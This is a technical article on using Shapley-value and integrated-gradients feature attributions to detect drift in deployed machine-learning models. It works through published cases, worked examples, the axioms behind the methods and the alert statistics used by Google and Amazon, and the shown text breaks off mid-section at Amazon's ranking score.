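# Shapley-value and integrated-gradients attributions as monitoring signals: what they measure and where they fail

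## Why monitor a model through its attributions?

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by assigning a signed number to each feature, or component, of the input, such as a column in a table, a pixel or a word. This number, the feature's attribution, measures how much the feature raised or lowered the output relative to some reference. Two prominent methods are Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, and integrated gradients, which add up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the real one. Researchers designed both to help people understand individual predictions. Since about 2019, engineers have also computed attributions continuously for models in service and treated a change in them as a warning that something has gone wrong.

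### Late labels and three kinds of shift

A deployed model is one that an organisation has trained and now uses on new data. For instance, a bank's fraud model takes the features of a card payment (amount, country, time since the last purchase) and returns a score, which is its prediction. The label records whether the payment was in fact fraudulent. If labels arrived immediately, the bank could simply count the model's errors and raise an alarm when the error rate rose.

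The true outcomes needed to check a model's predictions often arrive late or not at all. A cardholder may dispute a charge weeks afterwards, and a lender never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) puts the delay at days, weeks or months for fraud detection, credit lending and online advertising. Performance can fall a long way in that time, which *FMMO* (Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, 2026) calls a "silent failure". The people who use the model's output may be the first to notice. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* mentions fraud teams facing a spike in false positives and planners left with excess stock after the model overestimated demand.

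An operator without labels still has the inputs, the predictions and anything computed from them.

Input shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the input features X. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of rising wages, after which a lender's model sees applicants with higher incomes than before. Prediction shift is a change in the distribution of the outputs, as when a fraud model that used to flag one payment in two hundred starts to flag one in fifty. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between the features and the correct answer Y, as when borrowers with the same income and history default more often in a recession. The statistical literature reserves "covariate shift" for cases in which P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020)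 defines it this way.

Real events mix these kinds of change. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) mentions a data pipeline that switches a feature from feet to inches. The recorded values become twelve times larger, and the predictions probably change. The relation between the recorded value and the correct answer also changes, even though nothing in the world has changed.

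When a model's parameters are fixed, its predictions depend only on its inputs, and so do its attributions if the reference is also fixed. A pure concept shift, such as more defaults among the same applicants with the same scores, therefore leaves the inputs, predictions and attributions unchanged, so no monitor can detect it without labels. Attributions can help only with changes that affect the model's inputs.

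### The Google case

The standard success story comes from Google. In October 2019 a monitoring service alerted Claudiu Gruia, a software engineer who worked on models that recommend content to billions of users daily. The attribution of one feature, which the published account calls F1, had dropped suddenly, and so had the model's accuracy. Gruia retrained the model. In the new version two other features, F4 and F6, rose in importance and took the place of F1, and the model's quality recovered. Further investigation showed that an infrastructure migration had greatly reduced the coverage of F1, which a separate team produced. Coverage is the share of examples for which a feature has a usable value. F1 contributed little where its value was missing, so its attribution across examples fell.

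Taly and Sato, a research scientist and a developer advocate at Google, told this story in a post promoting attribution monitoring as a new function of the company's cloud platform. The post describes one success and does not report how many alerts fired over healthy features or how many failures triggered no alert. It also does not compare attributions with a simpler check. Counting missing values in F1 would probably have exposed the migration fault too, though it would not have shown that the model relied heavily on F1.

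In an earlier demonstration, described in *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a model on one year of hospital records to predict how long a procedure would take, then ran it on the following three years. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error. But when they divided the error, rather than the prediction, among the features, the plot for room 6 clearly showed where the mistake began. The same technique also revealed a fault they had not introduced, a temporary configuration problem in the electronic records that affected the general-anaesthesia feature.

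Dividing a model's error among its input features requires the correct answers. A hospital knows how long an operation took as soon as it ends, but a lender would have to wait until its loans were repaid or defaulted. Google's monitor divides up the prediction instead, so it can run immediately, but its attributions show what the model relies on, not whether the model is right.

Amazon built a similar monitor into its SageMaker platform, and Nigenda and colleagues describe a change in attributions as a possible early sign of falling quality. Amazon closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can still use it (AWS, *Feature attribution drift for models in production*). Google still offers attribution monitoring, along with separate checks on inputs and on predictions (Google Cloud, *Introduction to Model Monitoring*).

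### What attributions add to a check on raw inputs

Checks on raw inputs take less compute, so monitoring attributions needs a justification. Taly and Sato give several reasons for it, and three matter most.

One reason to monitor attributions is that they put every feature in the same units. A credit model might take an income in dollars, a postcode and an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text or an item), and no single measure of drift suits all of these. Their attributions are all in the units of the prediction score, so a change of 0.05 means the same amount of score whether it belongs to the income or to the postcode. Because attributions add up, an operator can also sum them over a whole embedding or a group of related features. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* gives the example of a loan's grade, sub-grade and purpose, which an operator can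 watch as one number.

Attributions also weight each change by its effect on the prediction. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a linear model and a feature that has no bearing on the target. However far that feature drifts, its attribution stays at zero, while a test on the raw inputs would raise an alarm. For a model with hundreds of mostly minor features, this could spare an operator from investigating many irrelevant alarms. But a change that affects predictions may not affect accuracy. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) objects that the Amazon and Google tools treat changing attributions as a sign of possible performance loss, which can mislead when the model is robust to the shift. Taly and Sato themselves list a few cases in which attribution alerts go wrong.

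The remaining reason is that attributions are sensitive to interactions, the parts of an output that depend on features jointly. Mougan and colleagues drew two uncorrelated features from bell curves and trained a tree-based model to predict their product. They then drew new data with a correlation of 0.2 between the features. Each feature's own distribution was unchanged, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two samples, found no significant difference in either (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁶. When the output is a product, each feature's attribution also depends on the other feature's value, so a change in their correlation changes the distributions of both attributions.

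The test used 50,000 samples from each distribution, so a tiny p-value shows that a difference exists but not that it is large. A direct check of the correlation would also have found the difference. But 300 features make 44,850 pairs, and checking them all would not show which pairs the model uses.

In another example from Mougan and colleagues, a model adds two features together. In the training data, the first feature lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In the new data, these ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution as before, but the average attribution of the first feature rises by 1 and that of the second falls by 1. As Mougan and colleagues point out, a check on predictions would miss this change. But if the sum is still the right answer, the model is as accurate as before, and an alert would send an engineer to look for a fault that does not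 exist.

### Signals and explanations

An explanation is meant for a person to read. For example, when a bank refuses a loan and the applicant asks why, an employee might report that a short credit history lowered the score by 0.3. That number has to be accurate for that applicant, and it is used only once.

A monitoring signal is a number that software compares over time. The software computes attributions for a reference window of earlier data that the operator treats as normal and for a live window of recent data. It raises an alert when the two sets of attributions differ by more than a threshold, so nobody needs to read the individual attributions. The reference window can be training data or past production data, and Google Cloud supports both. Google Cloud's live window is 24 hours by default and can be as short as one hour.

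The choice of reference window affects the amount of noise. In *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (2024), Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues at Meta compared two reference windows for advertising models: the hour before a suspected fault and the same hour on the previous day. The previous day's window gave less noise for features with a strong daily rhythm.

An operator judges a monitoring signal by two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alert when nothing that matters has changed, and a missed change is the absence of an alert when something has. The operator decides what matters, which is usually the model's performance. Lowering the alert threshold reduces missed changes but increases false alarms, so neither figure means much without the other. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) tests signals for monitoring a model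 that classifies graphs. The main signal tracks the importance that a learned explainer (not a Shapley method) assigns to the connections in each graph. It raised no alarms in 30 simulated streams with a harmless change. In 30 others, a rise in background density broke the model's statistical guarantee every time, and the signal missed all 30 changes. A companion signal, which tracked how importance was spread over types of connection, did detect the harmful change.

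These standards change what counts as a good attribution. Suppose a method overstates the contribution of income by 0.10 on every input. It gives every applicant a wrong figure, but it can still be used to detect change. If the true contribution falls from 0.20 in the reference window to 0.05 later, the attribution falls from 0.30 to 0.15, which is the same drop of 0.15 because the constant error cancels. If the bias instead depends on the inputs, it will change when they do, and the monitor will report drift that comes from the method. Random error also causes false alarms because it does not cancel. If the window average of an unbiased method varies by 0.15 from one run to the next, a threshold low enough to catch the drop will also be triggered by that variation.

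Vishnampet and colleagues at Meta accepted this trade-off, writing that their primary objective was precision and recall in finding the features behind a fault, not the accuracy of the attributions. Their crude method replaces one feature at a time with a fixed default value, the same in both windows, and records how the prediction changes. Across eleven cases of corrupted data, most of them simulated, the 30 features with the largest shifts included 15 of the 22 corrupted ones, a recall of 68 per cent. For ten of these cases, they also report results from a correlation-based method that needs less computation. It found 7 of the 20 corrupted features, a recall of 35 per cent, while the attributions found 13.

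So rough attributions can be useful, but Meta used them more narrowly than Google did. Meta detected problems from labels, using the ratio of predicted to observed user actions, and used attributions only to help locate the cause. Experts also reviewed the list of thirty features to catch false positives, which made up most of the list because no case had more than four corrupted features.

An attribution method can be too unstable to use for monitoring. Zafar and colleagues rejected LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to random variations of the input, because they could not have told whether a change in its output came from drift or from the random variations. They chose TreeSHAP, a Shapley method for tree-based models that gives stable results. But even stable attributions did not always reveal a change in the model's errors. In their experiments, the false-positive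 rate for protected groups rose sharply in some cases while the attributions stayed the same.

### Whole windows and single inputs

The alert about F1 concerned an average over many examples. A monitor can also score each input as it arrives by how unusual its attributions are compared with those in the reference window. Nigenda and colleagues make the same distinction for ordinary statistics, between detecting drift and identifying individual values that lie too many standard deviations from the mean.

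A normal window of data can still contain abnormal inputs. Mougan and colleagues train a second model to distinguish reference attributions from live ones, and if it does no better than chance, they classify the new data as a whole as normal. One corrupted payment among 10,000 would barely affect that result, because it shifts the average by a ten-thousandth of its own deviation. Conversely, if a lender's applicants used to range in age from 20 to 70 and are now all about 25, the window is plainly abnormal, although any one of them would have looked ordinary a year earlier.

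Noise is a bigger problem when attributions are used to score single inputs than when they are averaged over a window of inputs. Averaging over 10,000 independent inputs cuts random error to a hundredth of its size for one input, but a score for a single payment, or for a single prompt to a language model, gets no such reduction. Scoring each input also requires many more decisions. An hourly check on windows makes 24 decisions a day for each feature, while a system that scores a million inputs a day with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand produces a thousand false alarms daily. If the purpose is to block bad inputs, the system also has to make each decision before the model's output takes effect.

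## What do Shapley values and integrated gradients measure?

Whether a monitor averages attributions over a window or scores inputs one at a time, each attribution is one feature's share of the difference between the model's output for an input and its output for a reference. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) gives the example of a model that predicts credit default. The model's output was 1.00 for one borrower and averaged 0.53 over the data set, so the attributions had to add up to 0.47. The borrower's current unpaid balance accounted for 0.36 of this, and the other features together for the remaining 0.11.

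If a model adds up separate effects, each feature's share is obvious. When features act jointly, dividing their joint effect requires choosing a rule. Shapley values and integrated gradients are two such rules. They agree for some models, but for others they differ enough that only one would set off an alarm.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley introduced a rule in 1953 for dividing a sum that the players in a cooperative game earn together. To apply the rule to a prediction, researchers treat the features as players and the model's output as the sum. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published the best-known version, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), in 2017.

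The rule requires a payout for every possible group of players, but most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing. The operator therefore has to choose a value function, which defines the output when only some features are present. The simplest value function takes the absent features from a baseline, a single reference input. If x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline and S is the set of features present, then v(S) is the model's output when the features in S take their values from x and the rest take theirs from x′. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) also describes value functions that average the output over many reference inputs. Some fill in the absent features independently of the present ones (marginal attributions), and others use only values that occur together with the present ones (conditional attributions).

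Take the model f = x₁ + x₁x₂, the input (2, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). Two features make four possible sets:

| Features present | Input given to the model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ only | (2, 0) | 2 |
| x₂ only | (0, 3) | 0 |
| both | (2, 3) | 8 |

Shapley's rule adds the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in output. If x₁ is added first, x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets the remaining 6. If x₂ is added first, x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets 8. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, which is 5 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. These sum to the full difference of 8.

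For n features, the same calculation gives feature i the attribution

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set S. The first is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so 20 features require more than a million outputs. Two methods avoid most of this work. KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. TreeSHAP uses the branching structure of decision trees to compute the values without going through every set. The original version takes the likely values of absent features from the tree itself, as Lundberg explained to Sundararajan and Najmi in an email.

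### Integrated gradients

Shapley's rule switches each feature from its baseline value to its actual value in one jump. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed for neural networks, moves all the features together along a straight line from the baseline to the input. At each point on the line, the method takes the slope of the output with respect to each feature, which is how fast the output changes as that feature alone increases. A feature's attribution is its average slope along the line multiplied by the distance it has moved:

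IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In the example above, the point a fraction t of the way along the path is (2t, 3t). The slope for x₁ is 1 + x₂, or 1 + 3t, which averages 2.5. Since x₁ moves a distance of 2, its attribution is 5. The slope for x₂ is x₁, or 2t, which averages 1, and x₂ moves a distance of 3, so its attribution is 3. Both attributions match the Shapley values.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. With 20 steps, their formula gives 5.15 and 3.15 in the example, which total 8.30 instead of 8. They recommend checking this total and adding steps if it is too far off.

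Integrated gradients does not work on decision trees because it needs the model's gradients, and a tree's output is flat except where it jumps. Shapley values can be computed for any model because they need only its outputs.

With two features, Shapley values average over the two paths along the edges of a rectangle from the baseline to the input, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) illustrates why the results can match. For the product x₁x₂ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the attribution of x₁ is the area under the path and that of x₂ is the area above it. The diagonal cuts the square in half, so each feature gets one half. Each edge path gives the whole square to a different feature, so averaging the two paths also gives each feature one half.

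### Where the two methods disagree

The two methods give different attributions for x₁x₂² at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The output is zero unless both features are present, so whichever feature is added second gets all the credit. Averaging over both orders gives Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2. Integrated gradients instead follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, where the slopes are t² for x₁ and 2t² for x₂. Integrating these from t = 0 to 1 gives 1/3 and 2/3.

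*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the general rule for a product of powers, with each feature measured from its baseline. Shapley values divide the product equally among its features, while integrated gradients divides it in proportion to their exponents. In a product of two features with exponents 100 and 1, the first gets 100/101 of the total under integrated gradients and half under Shapley. The two methods gave the same attributions for x₁ + x₁x₂ because every exponent in it is 1.

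Differences of this kind matter little to a monitor, because it only detects changes. If x₁x₂² rises by 10%, both features' attributions rise by 10% under either method. An operator who switched methods would have to reset the thresholds, but the two monitors would otherwise behave alike.

The minimum of two features is a harder case. Suppose a lender calculates one credit limit from an applicant's income and another from their collateral, and its model returns the lower of the two, min(x₁, x₂). With a baseline of (0, 0), a small change in x₁ has these effects:

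| Input | Output | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.99, 1) | 0.99 | (0.99, 0) | (0.495, 0.495) |

On the straight line to (1.01, 1), x₁ is always larger than x₂, so the output equals x₂ all the way and x₁ gets no attribution. On the line to (0.99, 1), x₁ is always smaller and gets all of it. If the two features are exactly equal, integrated gradients is undefined, because the minimum has no gradient at any point on the line. (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make the same point about the maximum.) The Shapley values barely change across these inputs, because either feature alone gives an output of zero and whichever is added second always gets the full amount.

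Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the minimum function at (1, 3) and call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". Sundararajan and Najmi discuss the same function at (5, 1) and report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition gives 1/2 for each input.

Neural networks can easily compute the minimum of two inputs. Many are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, and min(x₁, x₂) equals x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, state that for networks with ReLU or maximum units there may be no fixed limit on how much integrated gradients can change relative to a change in the input. They give such a limit for models whose slopes change gradually, but it grows as the slopes change faster. Shapley values with a fixed baseline are steadier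 because each one is a weighted average of differences between two outputs. If the model's output never changes by more than K times the change in its input, no Shapley value changes by more than 2K times the change in the input.

Suppose that the share of the lender's applicants at (0.99, 1) rises from 40 per cent in the reference window to 60 per cent in the live window, and that the rest are at (1.01, 1) in both. The average output falls by 0.002. Under integrated gradients, the average attribution of x₁ rises from 0.396 to 0.594, while each average Shapley value falls by 0.001. If an alert fires when an average attribution changes by more than 0.05, only integrated gradients would trigger it. The alert would correctly reflect that income now sets the limit for most applicants, but an operator would be wrong to conclude from it that the predictions had changed much.

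Shapley values can miss a change that integrated gradients reveals. If the inputs change from (5, 1) to (1, 5), the output stays at 1 and the Shapley values stay at 1/2 each, although a different feature now determines the output. The integrated-gradients attributions change from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

### What the numbers do not measure

An attribution differs from the slope of the output at the input. In the first example, the slopes at (2, 3) are 4 and 2, but the attributions are 5 and 3. For a linear model, *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) gives a feature's Shapley value as its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. If a lender's model adds 0.01 to the score for every thousand dollars of income, the slope is the same for all applicants, but the attribution for income is 0 for an applicant with an average income and 0.2 for one who earns 20 thousand dollars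 more.

Some other attribution methods rely on the slope near the input. Gradient-times-input multiplies each feature's value by the slope at the input, which gives 8 and 6 in the first example, a total of 14 for an output of 8. LIME fits a simple model near the input and uses its coefficients. Both methods can fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient-times-input gives x no credit, although x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. LIME also gives x no credit if it samples only the flat part. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give x an attribution of 1.

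An attribution also does not measure the effect of changing the feature, even on the model's output. In the first example, resetting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 8, but x₁ has an attribution of 5 because x₂ gets half of the product term. Meta's one-feature-at-a-time method would give 8 for x₁ and 6 for x₂.

An attribution describes how the model uses a feature, not what would happen if someone changed that feature in the world. A credit model might give higher scores to people with a landline because they repaid more often in its training data. The attribution would correctly show that the model relies on landlines, but installing one would not make a borrower more likely to repay.

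Finally, an attribution does not measure how much a feature improves accuracy, because the value function does not include the correct answer. Suppose the true outcome is x₁ and the model predicts x₁ + x₂, where x₂ is noise with the same spread as x₁. The two features will have attributions of about the same size, although the model would be more accurate without x₂. Sundararajan and Najmi mention an older use of Shapley values that does address usefulness. It divides a regression's explained variance among the features, but it requires labels and a newly trained model for every set of features.

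### The axioms and the uniqueness theorems

Researchers usually justify these methods with axioms, which are properties that an attribution method ought to have. Shapley values with a single baseline and integrated gradients share most of them:

| Axiom | Requirement | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness (or efficiency) | Attributions add up to the output minus the baseline output | yes | yes |
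| Linearity (or additivity) | Attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions | yes | yes |
| Dummy | A feature that the model ignores gets zero | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values get equal attributions | yes | yes |
| Affine scale invariance | Changing a feature's units or zero point makes no difference if the model is adjusted to match | yes | yes |
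| Demand monotonicity | If the output never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature never lowers its attribution | yes | no |
| Proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, attributions are proportional to the features' values | no | yes |

Unlike checks on raw inputs, attributions share common units because of completeness, and they raise no alarms about features the model ignores because of the dummy axiom. Linearity also lets an operator attribute the average of several models by averaging their attributions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) uses such properties to derive guarantees for monitors. Scale invariance does not protect against a data pipeline that switches from feet to inches, because the invariance holds only if someone adjusts the model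 to match.

Integrated gradients violates demand monotonicity on the minimum function. Raising x₁ from 0.99 to 1.01 never lowers the output, but it cuts the attribution of x₁ from 0.99 to 0. Shapley values violate proportionality in an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, where the function is the cube of the sum of two features and the baseline is (0, 0). At (5, 1) the output is 216. Integrated gradients attributes 180 to the first feature and 36 to the second, the same five-to-one ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

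Both methods also depend only on the model's outputs, not on how it computes them. DeepSHAP, a faster approximation of Shapley values that works through a neural network layer by layer, does depend on how the network computes its outputs. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the product of three features that all equal 1, with a baseline of zero. DeepSHAP attributes 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 to the features if the network multiplies the first two together first, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it starts with the last two. Reorganising the network without changing its outputs could therefore trigger an alarm in a monitor that tracks DeepSHAP attributions.

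Shapley's uniqueness theorem states that, for a given value function, only one attribution method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry. Without symmetry, an operator could always add the features in the same order and still satisfy the other three axioms. In the first example, this would give attributions of 2 and 6, or 8 and 0 in the reverse order.

The theorem leaves open which value function to use. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this makes the theorem much less helpful than it seems, because different value functions give very different attributions for the same prediction. The theorem also leaves open which model output to divide among the features. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out that a logistic regression has three possible outputs: the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, to which each feature adds separately), the probability and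 the final decision.

Whether an alarm sounds can depend on whether the attributions explain the model's log-odds or its probability. Suppose the log-odds are x₁ + x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (4, 1). The Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ are 4 and 1 for the log-odds, and about 0.372 and 0.121 for the probability. If x₁ rises to 6, its attribution for the log-odds rises from 4 to 6, but its attribution for the probability rises only from about 0.372 to 0.383, because the probability was already close to 1.

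The uniqueness claims for integrated gradients have needed correction. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods, which add up slopes along some path from the baseline to the input, satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and independence from the model's programming. They took this result from economic work on cost-sharing, where costs never fall as demand rises. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that it does not carry over to neural networks if paths may not double back, as they may not in the economic work. For the product x₁x₂, they take a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) that detours through (0, 1) and (1, 1). Adding up slopes along this path satisfies all four axioms but attributes 1 to x₁ and −1 to x₂, although the output is zero at both ends and x₂ ends where it began.

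They repaired the claim by adding an axiom that no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as the features move from baseline to input. The axioms still allow any average of attributions along paths that do not double back, which includes both Shapley values and integrated gradients.

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. Lerma and Lucas found a counterexample. Symmetry restricts the path only when two features have equal values in both the baseline and the input, so the path can curve otherwise. They call their example artificial and see no reason to give up straight paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved that, among methods that use a single path that never doubles back, only integrated gradients satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

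These theorems show which method follows from which axioms, but not which set of axioms is right for monitoring. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely. None of the axioms in the table limits how much an attribution can change when the input changes slightly, so a method can satisfy every axiom its supporters require and still jump, as integrated gradients does for the minimum function.

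### A measured disagreement

Sundararajan and Najmi compared baseline and conditional Shapley values on real data. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients to predict the progress of the disease a year later. Training set the coefficients of seven of the ten features to zero, so the model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. When they computed attributions for 20 patients, the baseline method gave the seven unused features zero, as the dummy axiom requires, but the conditional method gave them non-zero values.

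Conditional attributions can credit a feature the model doesn't use if that feature carries information about features it does use. For example, if age is correlated with blood pressure in the data, knowing a patient's age changes the expected prediction of a model that uses blood pressure but ignores age. A shift in an unused feature could therefore trigger an alarm in a monitor based on conditional attributions, but not in one based on baseline Shapley values.

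The conditional attributions were also sensitive to small changes in the data. When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise, all ten features received identical attributions. They had estimated the conditional averages from patients with the same feature values, and after the noise no two patients shared a value. Any one value then identified the patient and fixed the prediction, so the first feature in an order received all the credit. Averaging over patients with similar values reduced the problem, but the attributions then depended on how similar the values had to be. A data pipeline that began to record more decimal places could change the attributions in the same way while barely changing the predictions.

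The experiment used one small data set and a linear model, so it cannot show how often the methods give different results in practice. But even with a linear model, the simplest possible test, two methods both called Shapley values differed on which features mattered at all.

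## How are attributions turned into an alarm?

A fraud model with 40 features that scores 100,000 payments a day has four million attributions a day, and a monitor has to reduce them to a single decision about whether to send an alert. The operator first picks a model output to attribute. The software then samples inputs, computes their attributions, summarises each window, compares the live window with the reference window and checks the difference against a threshold. The summary step discards the most information. Google's and Amazon's monitors also differ most at this step, so the same change in attributions can trigger an alert in one and not in the other.

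### Choosing an output

A model that predicts a single number, such as a house price, has only one output to attribute. A classifier gives each class a score, and every feature has a separate attribution for each score. Taly and Sato recommend attributing the score of the class that counts as the model's decision, usually the class with the highest score. If other software uses only one of the scores, such as the score for "fraud", they consider it reasonable to attribute that score for every input.

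With two classes whose scores add up to 1, this choice affects only the signs of the attributions. A feature that adds 0.3 to the score for "fraud" takes 0.3 from the score for "not fraud", so a monitor that uses only absolute values gives the same result either way.

With three or more classes, a monitor that tracks attributions for the predicted class can raise false alarms. Suppose a model sorts customers' messages into "billing", "technical" and "other", and the word "invoice" has an attribution of +0.3 for "billing" and −0.2 for "technical". A message that scores 0.41 for "billing" and 0.40 for "technical" is classified as "billing". If a slight change in wording reverses those two scores, the attribution of "invoice" for the predicted class jumps from about +0.3 to about −0.2. When many messages lie close to this boundary, the monitor will report a large drift although the scores have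 barely moved.

Computing attributions for the "billing" output on every message avoids the jump, but the monitor could then miss messages moving from "technical" to "other". Amazon's monitor compares each class separately, according to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*. This covers all the classes, but making more comparisons increases the likelihood of an alert caused by chance.

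### Sampling inputs and computing attributions

Amazon's software stores the live model's inputs and outputs and analyses them in hourly batches. It delays each job by a random time of up to twenty minutes so customers' jobs do not all start on the hour. Nigenda and colleagues found that storing the data changed processor and memory use by less than 1 per cent. That figure does not include the processing needed to compute the attributions, which a separate job does later.

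Computing KernelSHAP attributions takes far more computation than making a prediction because KernelSHAP runs the model many times for each input. At 1,000 runs per input, a day's 100,000 payments would need 100 million runs, and a random sample of 1 per cent would need one million. Google Cloud lets the operator set the share of requests to log and logs all of them by default.

A sample of payments may contain very few of the rare cases. If the model flags one payment in two hundred, a sample of 1,000 contains about five flagged payments, and the attribution summary for a feature that matters only for flagged payments depends on those five.

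Both windows need the same model, attribution method and background set, or the comparison will pick up differences in setup. Alongside the attributions, Amazon's monitor reports an expected value, which AWS defines as the mean prediction on the background set. If this value changes between windows, the model or the background set has changed, and the windows are no longer comparable.

### Summarising a window

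The simplest summary of a feature is its signed mean, the average of its attributions in the window. Because of completeness, the signed means of all the features add up to the average prediction minus the reference output. If the average prediction rises by 0.1, the changes in the signed means show how that 0.1 divides among the features. But positive and negative attributions cancel, so a feature that strongly raises half the predictions and strongly lowers the other half can have a signed mean of zero.

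In 2021, Google chose the mean absolute value, which averages the sizes of the attributions and ignores their signs. Taly and Sato mention two alternatives that compare whole distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They preferred the mean absolute value because it is relatively simple and changes in it have the same units as the prediction score.

The table compares these summaries for a lender's model. In the reference window, income has an attribution of +0.2 for half the applicants and −0.2 for the other half. The last column gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two windows.

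| Attributions of income | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: half +0.2, half −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Live: half +0.4, half −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Live: all +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Live: a quarter +0.4, a quarter −0.4, half 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

If half the applicants used to earn 20 thousand dollars more than average and half 20 thousand less, a linear model could give income an attribution of +0.2 for the first group and −0.2 for the second. If the lower earners then stopped applying, every remaining applicant would have an attribution of +0.2. Income alone would have raised the average prediction by 0.2, but Google's summary would not show the change because the mean absolute value would be the same as before. A separate check on predictions would probably catch it.

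Mean absolute attributions also cannot be summed across features to measure a group's contribution. Suppose a loan's grade has an attribution of +0.3 and its sub-grade −0.3 on every input. Each has a mean absolute attribution of 0.3, but their combined contribution is zero. To monitor them as a group, an operator has to add the two attributions for each input before taking the absolute value.

AWS's *Parameters to Monitor Attribution Drift* lists the three summaries Amazon offers: the mean absolute value, the median and the mean square. The median can hide a feature that matters only occasionally. If a warning sign of fraud is present in 2 per cent of payments and has an attribution of zero in the rest, its median is zero whether or not the sign still works. The mean square gives extra weight to large attributions. A feature with an attribution of 1 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the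 others has the same mean absolute value as a feature with 0.01 on every input, but its mean square is a hundred times larger.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance detects all three changes in the table but ignores their size and direction. If every attribution moves from 0.100 to 0.101, the distance is 1, the maximum, just as it would be if they all moved to 0.9. Nigenda and colleagues deal with a similar problem for raw inputs by testing whether two averages differ by more than a tolerance the operator sets, instead of whether they differ at all. An operator could apply the same test to attributions.

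All of these summaries treat each feature separately, so they don't capture how attributions combine on a single input. Suppose that in both the reference and live windows, income and debt each have attributions of +0.2 for half the applicants and −0.2 for the rest. In the reference window, the two always have opposite signs, so they cancel and every prediction equals the reference output. In the live window, they always have the same sign, so half the predictions are 0.4 above the reference output and half are 0.4 below it. Every summary of either feature is still the same in both windows.

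### Amazon's ranking score

Amazon's alarm discards even the sizes of the live attributions. It sorts the features by their summarised attributions and compares the live order with the reference order, using normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a score that engineers also use to judge the order of search results:

NDCG = DCG / iDCG, where DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) and iDCG = Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1).

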